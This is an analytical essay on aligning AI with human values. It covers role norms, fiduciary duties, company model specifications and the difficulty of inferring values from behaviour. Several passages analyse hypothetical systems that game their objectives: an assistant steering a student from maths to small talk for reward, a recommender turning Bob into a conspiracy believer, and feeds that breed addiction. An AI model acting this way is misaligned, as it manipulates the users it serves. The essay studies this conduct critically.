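Not all AI researchers who reject wellbeing as a target want to return to preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review selected papers that cite four influential works on training AI systems, including several on human feedback, so its sample probably overrepresents researchers who work with preferences.

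Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Preferences are not basic, because people form them from values and reasons.
2. People can often weigh their values against each other for a narrow task. When buying groceries or planning a trip, they know roughly how much quality is worth in money, or comfort in time. A reward function can represent such preferences, but people may have no settled exchange rate for larger decisions, such as which career to choose.
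3. The ratings that developers use to train chatbots are also narrow. Raters judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful. They don't judge whether it is good for the user's life as a whole, so in practice developers are already training chatbots to meet the standards of a role.
4. An assistant that helps someone for years will see their preferences change. Some changes come from learning, and a system could allow for those by estimating informed preferences. Others come from drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to an addictive environment, and the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.
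5. The person's preferences therefore cannot tell the assistant how to help when they conflict. It needs standards of good assistance, and it can use preferences as evidence about the person it is helping.

Giving an assistant a separate reward function for each task would not solve the problem if the assistant tried to maximise its total reward. Suppose it earns 0.6 for an hour of maths tutoring, which is difficult, and 0.9 for an hour of small talk. It would then earn more by steering a student from maths to small talk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that have preferences within each task but none between tasks, although they say it remains unclear how to do this at scale.

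They make four suggestions about what a good assistant does:

- It stays uncertain about what a person wants, and is careful about applying a preference from one part of their life to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best or trying to optimise their life.
- It respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them.
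- It respects other people. It might try to dissuade someone who wants to cause harm out of anger, and it might refuse to cause harm directly.

Developers could ask people to judge how well a system meets such standards and train it on their answers. Interviews like those used to build the moral graph could help identify the standards. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, but developers would treat this as a separate task from teaching it how to assist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to help negotiate its standards.

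Under this approach, a system can respond sensibly to the viewer who says "Stop me at eleven" and then taps at half past twelve. Suppose an executive tells a human assistant to hold all calls after six, then asks for a call at seven. A good assistant would mention the earlier instruction and, if the executive insisted, put the call through. If the executive had said "even if I beg", a good assistant might refuse. In either case, the assistant can follow the executive's instructions without knowing whether the executive's life would go better with fewer calls.

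### Whether role norms need a view of the user's good

The standards for a good assistant nevertheless seem to depend on some view of the user's good. An assistant that puts someone's values ahead of their request has to decide which better represents the person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that such an assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting against "their better nature", which requires an idea of which part of the person is better. They also want it to allow only acceptable kinds of change in a person's values. Without some view of what is bad about addiction, it is hard to explain why becoming addicted would not be acceptable.

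Many human roles also depend on some view of a person's good. A doctor needs to know what health is, and a swimming teacher needs to know that drowning is bad. Defenders of role norms can reply that a role limits which parts of a person's good matter. A dietitian needs a view about food but not about the client's marriage. A librarian can find the book a reader wants and mention that it is out of date, without having an opinion on whether reading is the best use of the reader's time.

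This reply works well for a maths tutor or a music app but less well for a general assistant, which someone might ask about their diet, their marriage and their job in a single evening. The assistant's role doesn't show which of these it can ignore, so it needs at least a rough idea of what is good for people. Role norms can still restrict how it uses that idea, for example by requiring it to ask before interfering, explain its reasons and accept a refusal.

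### The fiduciary version

Some legal scholars would base the norms on fiduciary law, which requires people such as lawyers, doctors and trustees to act loyally for those who depend on them. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that many online companies are in a similar position, because they know a great deal about their users, who can find out very little about the companies. He concluded that these companies should have a duty not to use people's data against them, although he thought their duties should be narrower than a doctor's.

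If a platform had good evidence that more watch time was harming a group of users, a duty of loyalty could bar it from giving watch time extra weight when ranking posts for them just to sell more advertising. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already have duties to shareholders. If a platform makes its money by holding people's attention, its directors may not be able to be loyal to both users and shareholders.

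Fiduciaries also need some view of their clients' interests, but the law often lets clients make the most important decisions themselves. A lawyer may advise a client to accept a settlement, but the client decides. Fiduciary law can also accommodate people who want to be bound. Someone can put money into a trust on terms they cannot later undo, and the trustee must follow them even if that person changes their mind. A company that offered viewers a firm lock could accept a similar duty not to weaken it when the company wanted more late-night viewing.

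### What AI companies' documents say

AI companies' published descriptions of how their models should behave combine role norms with concern for the user's good. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic compares its model, Claude, to a person who has good values and is also extremely good at their job. Anthropic asks Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and to respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy.

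Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, while someone who has said they want to improve their skills may need a different kind of help. Claude can give emotional support to a person who relies on it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

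This leaves a lot to Claude's judgement. It usually has to predict from a short conversation what someone would endorse on reflection, and the person may never have thought about it. A willing addict would also endorse the habit on reflection, so any reason for Claude to discourage it would have to come from concern for their long-term wellbeing. The document asks Claude to weigh such considerations but gives no formula.

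OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority, in which OpenAI's rules come before developers' instructions, and developers' instructions come before users'. It also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, and tells it not to flatter people. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on real-world ties, which says the model may respond warmly to someone who treats it as a companion, but should support their relationships with other people and not encourage isolation.

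Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. Each company also has the final say over its own document, so neither document is the kind of negotiated standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind.

### Law as a limit on choice

Laws can restrict addictive design whether or not users ask for help. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and the European Commission issued findings on Facebook and Instagram in July 2026. California's SB 976 restricts feeds that use children's data to select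 posts for them, unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law as a violation of free speech, and courts were still ruling on the dispute in August 2026. Companies and some researchers dispute whether heavy use of social media is an addiction. The World Health Organization recognises gambling and gaming disorders, but neither its classification nor the American Psychiatric Association's manual lists a social media disorder. Hours of use would be poor evidence of one, since people may spend them working or keeping in touch with distant relatives. Repeated failures to cut down, along with harm to the rest of a person's life, would be better evidence. Lawmakers don't necessarily need a diagnosis to justify rules for children, though, because the usual complaint about paternalism is that it treats adults like children.

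## Whether data can separate a mistake from a value

Suppose somebody throws away their cigarettes every morning and buys another pack every evening. They may want to stop and keep failing, or they may enjoy smoking and throw the pack away only because their family disapproves. The Bayesian method that Evans and colleagues tried on Alice and her donuts could distinguish between explanations like these, but only because the researchers had listed possible biases beforehand. Without some such assumption about biases, no amount of behavioural data can show which explanation is right.

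### Why any behaviour fits any values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the causes of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, ignorance and weakness of will. They assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

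Even this observer would find that many combinations of values and planner fit the smoker.

| What the smoker values | How the smoker acts on it |
|---|---|
| Not smoking | Follows their values in the morning and acts against them in the evening |
| Smoking | Acts against their values in the morning and follows them in the evening |
| Throwing packs away in the morning and buying them in the evening | Always does what they value most |
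| Keeping packs in the morning and not buying them in the evening | Always does what they value least |
| Nothing | Throws packs away in the morning and buys them in the evening, whatever they value |

The last row shows how to prove that every set of values is compatible with every pattern of behaviour. Any values, such as a passion for stamps, fit the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores them and produces that behaviour. Asking the smoker doesn't avoid the problem, because saying "I want to stop" is also behaviour. It is evidence of a wish to stop only if people tend to say what they want, which is an assumption about the planner.

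Being cautious doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a system can hide the cigarettes or hand them over, and the right choice is worth 1 to the smoker and the wrong one −1. Tossing a coin yields 0 on average, a loss of 1 compared with the right choice. No other strategy guarantees a smaller loss, and the largest possible loss is 2. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a system does, there are some values for which its loss is at least half the worst possible.

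### Why simpler explanations are no better

The last three rows look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the values and the planner. Their argument has four steps:

1. Running the planner on the values reproduces the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
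2. A description of the behaviour needs only a short addition to become one of the contrived explanations. For the third row, the addition is "score 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest score".
3. The contrived explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few more characters and leaves the behaviour unchanged. This turns the first row into the second, and the third into the fourth.

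The proof covers any programming language that can briefly express the few operations involved. Without this condition, someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, and so the simplest. The proof shows that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the sensible one, or even establish whether the smoker values smoking or its opposite.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their reasons are informal: a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because a system would still have to guess if the explanations were equally simple.

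They concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about values or planning that observation alone cannot supply. This does not prove that nobody can know what a smoker values. People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree, which is why hardly anyone would take the fourth row seriously.

Examining a person's thought process would help separate mistakes from values only if we made further assumptions. In one example, Alice bets on a strong poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is better. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we could tell which explanation was right, provided we knew that a particular variable stood for her chance of winning. Similarly, brain research can show that an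 addict wants a drug more without liking it more, but someone has to decide whether the wanting or the liking reflects what the addict values.

### When the planner is known

Even if we know how a person plans, we may not be able to tell what they value. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study people who divide the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit +30. Before joining, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, and a resolute person joins and exercises as planned.

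Now compare that naive person with another, who simply likes being a member.

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Second person | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For the second person too, joining is worth +1 and exercising is worth −1 when the time comes. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, each person joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. Without discounting, the first would gain 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best to join and go home. Even with an exact model of how both people discount and unlimited observations of these choices, a system could not infer which of them needed encouragement to exercise. Similarly, a smoker who buys nicotine patches and leaves them in a drawer may badly want to stop, or may just find it reassuring to own them.

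Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions cannot be distinguished by observing the behaviour of naive and sophisticated people in tasks that end after a limited number of steps. They also proved that, in almost any such task, the behaviour of someone who discounts in this way fits several reward functions that give different predictions of what the person would do if they discounted consistently.

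New situations can reduce this kind of ambiguity. If the gym offered a binding contract to exercise, the first person would value it at −16/2 + 30/3 = +2 when joining, and the second at −0.5. But the contrived explanations would also fit the response to the contract. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparing experts who plan different distances ahead as another possibility. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity will never be realistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

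People can also be wrong about how good their experiences were. Suppose 30% of a series' episodes are good, and a viewer remembers all of these as good, along with half the bad ones. The viewer will act as though 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 65% were good. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved that an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish such a person from an unbiased one whose experiences really are that good.

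A system can test for confirmation bias, in which people discount bad outcomes more heavily the more confident they already are, by deliberately arranging a run of disappointments from one option. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds separated the two kinds of user well. Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real users and want a ban on fabricating outcomes. They also point out that a user who persists may be right.

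### Learning the mistakes from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be as misleading as assuming none. A student who starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline has probably underestimated the work, but a system looking for present bias might conclude that they enjoy writing all night. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planning process instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned, then worked backwards through it to infer those people's values.

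The simulated people moved around small grids in search of rewards. Each kind had its own bias, such as overconfidence or naive present bias, and planned in the same way on every grid. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues added one of two assumptions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 examples that specified what the person valued. In the other, they initialised the network as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted it. They then measured how much of the available reward a system would collect by acting on the inferred values.

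| Planner | Share of available reward, averaged over all simulated people |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann rule | 80% |
| Learned, with some values known | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned from scratch | 3% |

For people with naive present bias, the network that learned from scratch predicted 71% of moves on new grids, compared with 62% for the one that started as a nearly perfect planner. Yet the network that learned from scratch had learned almost nothing about what these people valued. Similarly, a system could predict every cigarette a smoker buys without having learned whether smoking is worth anything to them.

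The learned planners were also approximate. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the learned planners collected about 87% of the available reward, compared with 98% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues judged that this loss outweighed the benefit of adapting to unknown biases, and recommended combining data with what researchers already know about human mistakes.

Later studies were more encouraging about inferring values with an assumed bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, showed that a known bias can make behaviour more informative. In their example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two nearby rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the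 assumed planner cause only small errors in the inferred values. This does not help a researcher who has mistaken the smoker in the first row for the smoker in the second, because that error is not small.

### Discarding suspect choices

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) avoids the problem by ranking options directly from choices, without looking for hidden values. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Before applying this rule, an analyst may discard choices that seem to be poor guides to the person's wellbeing.

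Suppose that in the morning our smoker prefers no cigarettes to one, and one to five. In the evening they prefer one to five, and five to none. They never choose five when they could have one, so the rule ranks one above five. Their morning and evening choices conflict when none is compared with one or with five, so the rule doesn't rank those pairs. A system could therefore stop recommending five cigarettes when one is available, but the rule wouldn't determine whether the person should smoke at all. Smoking nothing ranks first if the analyst discards the evening choices, while one cigarette ranks first if the analyst discards the morning choices.

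The rule never ranks options in a circle, and no rule that respects all the remaining choices can rank more options. But it doesn't determine which choices to discard. In the working-paper version, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a dispute in which one side trusts the earlier choice because distance protects it from lapses of self-control, and the other trusts the later choice because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. They conclude that patterns of choice cannot resolve the dispute. Evidence that a cue triggered the evening choice, as in their theory of addiction, might justify discarding it, but only for someone who already thinks that choices triggered by cues should count for less.

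They assume, as a normative matter, that choices deserve respect simply because they are choices. They also need to separate the options from the circumstances in which people choose. If a cigarette chosen at breakfast and one chosen after dinner counted as different goods, the smoker's choices would not conflict, but they also could not guide anyone choosing on the smoker's behalf.

### Inferring the state of mind

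In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) propose that designers use psychology to infer people's state of mind from their behaviour. They compare this to sonar. A submarine crew calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return, but they also need physics to work out how fast sound travels through the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If they use the wrong speed, collecting more echoes won't correct the distance. Similarly, collecting more clicks won't correct a wrong theory of why people click.

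Psychology can suggest which behaviour to trust less. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit of Facebook in the United States, which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after accounting for users' interest in the content. When researchers asked users, the users valued both groups' posts about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These findings suggest that the feed had learned from automatic reactions that users would not endorse.

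The theory also shows what else to record. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift, but programs that learn from their diagnoses typically have no data on how long the radiologists had been working. For the smoker, useful records might include the time of day, how tired they were and who else was smoking.

The normative assumption here is that deliberate judgements represent a person better than automatic ones. The comparison with sonar is weakest here. Physicists can check the speed of sound over a known distance, but researchers can't check a theory of smoking in the same way, because they don't already know any smoker's true values.

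### Trusting one signal

A platform might pick one user action whose meaning seems clear and use it to interpret the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with notifications sent to millions of Twitter users. They assumed people never press "See less often" on a notification they value. They had considered trusting the "favourite" button, but people also use it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

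Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, half of them unwanted, and people open 500. They press "See less often" on 50, of which they had opened 10. If those 50 are typical of unwanted notifications, people opened 20% of the unwanted ones, or 100. The other 400 they opened were wanted, so an opened notification has an 80% chance of being wanted.

The calculation fails if opening a notification makes people more likely to complain about it, for example because they need to read it first. If people had opened 40 of the 50, the same reasoning would imply that they opened 400 unwanted notifications, and the chance would fall to 20%. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem. In their first realistic model, the chance that a user valued a notification was 32% after a click and 25% after watching a video, even though they had assumed 50% for notifications in general. Once they accounted for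 how opening or clicking a notification affects complaints, the figures rose to 65% and 77%.

They preferred the second model partly because it matched their expectation that watching a video is a sign of value, which is the very assumption in doubt for the late-night viewer. They also had to assume that none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random were valuable, and that half of the ones its algorithm had chosen were.

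The main normative assumption is that an explicit refusal shows what a person values. For smoking, the equivalent signal might be a call to a helpline for quitting. A system that relied on these calls would learn little about people who want to quit but never call, and could easily mistake them for contented smokers.

### What language models know about people

Language models might supply the assumptions that people make about each other. They learn from text in which people describe temptations, regrets and excuses, so a model given a description of our smoker would probably suggest that the smoker has tried and failed to quit, rather than that they always do what they value least. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the building of models that infer beliefs, goals and desires from behaviour. *MindZero* (2026) infers a user's current beliefs and goals from all their actions so far, so that an assistant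 can offer help without being asked.

A system that infers values from behaviour has to predict what people will do given their state of mind, as well as recognise that state of mind. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested models up to GPT-5 on stories that require working out what a character knows. The larger models were generally good at this, but their accuracy fell by at least 30% when they had to predict what the character would do. Biechy and colleagues also used a language model as the observer in their tests for bias. At best, it scored a biased user higher than an unbiased one 92% of the time, but it was less accurate at deciding whether a given user was biased.

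Using a language model in this way assumes that what people commonly regard as a mistake is a mistake for the person being modelled. People don't always agree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which of their own choices were rational. A model might also apply the common view to everyone, assuming that every smoker is struggling to stop or recommending an early night to every viewer.

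## Whose judgement counts when the person changes

The smoker who throws away a pack every morning and buys another every evening alternates between the same two moods. Other people change permanently, and a system that serves them may contribute to the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

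It is unclear which Alice the assistant should obey, and the question gets harder if the assistant caused the change. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. The later Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

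### A model in which the person changes

Engineers usually describe a task like the assistant's as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a in state s, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A single reward function R(s, a, s′) scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

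Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process differs from the ordinary kind in two ways:

- The system's action can change the person as well as the world. The probability of each outcome is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), where θ′ is the person's next state of mind.
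- Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). It can score any step, including steps that happen when the person is in a different state of mind. The earlier Alice can therefore score a burger that the later Alice will eat.

If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the system should presumably follow it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose whose scores to use. Making θ part of the state s doesn't avoid this choice, because the designer still has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice scores the burger. Once the designer has decided, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again.

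### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates these actions very differently depending on which state he is in.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

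One apparently reasonable policy is to score each step by how Bob feels about it at the time, and add up the scores:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob isn't yet a believer. Every later one scores +100. The best policy therefore depends on the planning horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account.

| Steps considered | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it keeps showing him conspiracy theories |
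|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If a system judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step and considers three or more steps, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he would hate the idea if asked now. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders built to maximise total engagement over time come close to following this rule, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when they click.

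Someone could defend the rule by saying that if the believer really gets that much out of conspiracy theories, Bob is better off believing them. This defence assumes that two selves score on the same scale and that it makes sense to add their scores. That assumption can lead to strange results even when the selves agree. Suppose an app can put a user into a mood in which they score everything 20 points higher. In their normal mood, they score being left alone at 5 and being worked on by the app at 0. In the induced mood, they score these at 25 and 20. Leaving them alone for ten steps totals 50. Working on them for nine steps and leaving them alone for the tenth totals 185 (0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight and 25 for the last), so the system does this even though the user prefers being left alone in both moods.

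### Derek, who wanted to be a poet

If rewarding a system for pleasing the later Bob gives it a reason to change Bob into that person, the obvious remedy is to count only the person's initial evaluation. Carroll and colleagues test this on a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

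An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences will get him to start writing and then keep him writing. By his new evaluation, each step scores −10, so a hundred steps score −1,000, but the assistant ignores these scores. A system that ignores a person's later preferences can still change those preferences, because getting the outcome they most want now may change what they want later.

The same rule can also prevent people from changing when they otherwise would. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will go on showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Asking him again every few months may not help, because a believer will keep asking for more. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot whose client, Charlie, at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that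 served those initial preferences might encourage the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the two above. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the system considers at least three steps, unless otherwise noted.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | What goes wrong |
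|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted | Left alone | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry until the last step | Any influence is acceptable if the final self approves |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | It can lock preferences in or make later selves miserable |
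| Natural shifts | That of the person they would have become without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | It can't help people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | Left alone | It may leave the system almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | It allows influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
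| Privileged reward | That of one chosen self, such as a better-informed one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose, and serving that self can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the person could become | Left alone | Left alone | It often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward, since converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step. He scores that step at 10 if left alone, but at 100 if he looks back on it as a believer. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them, for example through flattery.

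ParetoUD is their own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total according to the self with state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it couldn't improve for any self without making it worse for another. This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future self would prefer its own career, but all of Taylor's selves think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career, although the rule doesn't determine which.

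For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. In his natural state, he scores every conspiracy theory 110 points below being left alone, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. The believer would score inaction far lower, but that objection has no effect because the rule compares every policy with inaction. The more ways a person could change, the more selves have a veto, and a single self that prefers inaction to every alternative is enough to stop the system from acting.

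### Why a shorter planning horizon is no cure

Since the recommender converts Bob only if it considers at least three steps, a designer might limit it to two. This rules out some influence, because a system that considers only two steps can't discover a strategy that takes twenty. It also makes slow influence less worthwhile. But a short horizon can hide the drawbacks of influence as well as the benefits.

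Suppose a platform has to choose one of three feeds and stick with it. Ordinary news earns 5 points of engagement a day. Clickbait earns 8 on the first day but only 3 a day after that, because users lose trust in the platform. A habit-forming feed earns 2 a day for three days while the habit develops, then 9 a day.

| Days considered | News | Clickbait | Habit-forming feed | Platform's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
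| 1 | 5 | 8 | 2 | Clickbait |
| 4 | 20 | 17 | 15 | News |
| 10 | 50 | 35 | 69 | Habit-forming feed |

A designer who lengthened the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore cause addiction instead. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but it is still unknown whether real recommenders also learn harmful long-term strategies. In these figures a horizon of four days avoids both problems, but a platform whose users form habits faster would need a different horizon, and there might not be one that works.

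They also proved a general result for simple cases where the person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run than the system could ever get from the unchanged person, then maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always leads the system to influence the person.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube chose videos one at a time, based on how much watching it predicted each would lead to over the whole session. If engineers keep retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like one that plans the whole session.

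### Addiction and recovery

Addiction fits this model because use changes the user. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a heavy smoker's days are worse than a non-smoker's, but a cigarette improves the smoker's day more. A system that could measure the value of whole days would gain nothing by getting anyone addicted, while one that measured how much people wanted the next cigarette would score higher if people were addicted. Real-time reward is safer when the measure is good, but it does not protect against an addiction that people enjoy.

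Recovery has the same structure as addiction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energetic Diana scores them at 100 and −100. These are exactly Bob's numbers, but many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the scores and the probabilities can give both answers. (Some people would also say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone.)

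Suppose Bob's numbers describe somebody who doesn't want to become addicted but would be glad of it afterwards, and Diana's describe an addict who doesn't want treatment but would be glad of it afterwards. Real-time and final reward recommend both the addiction and the treatment, while initial reward and ParetoUD recommend neither. Privileged reward can recommend only the treatment if the designer chooses the unaddicted self in both cases, but then the designer has already decided that addiction is the worse state, which a willing addict would dispute.

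Addicts who want to quit are easier to help, because their present and recovered selves agree. Even so, ParetoUD might forbid treatment, because it depends on their preferences in every state of mind they could reach, including withdrawal, when they may want only the drug.

The objectives that compare the person with how they would have developed without the system are also ambiguous, because "without the system" can mean several things. Researchers who study how feeds amplify content have compared feeds with posts in date order, random recommendations and no platform at all. For someone who has used an app every night for five years, carrying on as usual would preserve the habit, whereas removing the app might end it. If the designer treats carrying on as the baseline, the system counts as influencing the person when it helps them stop, but not when it leaves them addicted.

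### Telling a change from noise

Before deciding whether a change should count, a system needs evidence that it happened. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained from a transplant, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that the researchers repeated twice in every session.

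People changed their answers to the repeated comparisons about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models matched, which is hard to explain if people were only making random mistakes. Some people came to rely on fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Even a consistent trend is ambiguous, because someone who relies on fewer features may have worked out what matters to them or become tired of the task. Similarly, Alice's order for fast food might reflect a new view of life or a bad day. One order couldn't show which, and a steady series of them would show that she had changed but not why.

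### Attempts to say which changes are legitimate

Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. Treatment for a reluctant addict passes this test, but so does turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a nudge may have manipulated the judgement that approves of it. He suggested that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. This protects Bob, and it allows treatment for an addict who wants to quit. It also rules out treatment for the reluctant addict, unless that person already gives some weight to what their later self will think. (ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test from single nudges to whole policies.)

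Pettigrew had already developed the idea of weighting different selves in his 2019 book, *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A person deciding what to do takes a weighted average of how their past, present and future selves would score each option. With only a present and a later self, this is

value = (1 − w) × present self's score + w × later self's score

where w is the weight of the later self. Suppose a reluctant addict scores quitting at −10 compared with carrying on, and would score it at +20 after recovering. The average favours quitting if 20w is more than 10(1 − w), so w has to be more than a third. But suppose somebody who isn't addicted scores taking up the drug at −10, and would score it at +20 once addicted. Any weight above a third then favours taking it up.

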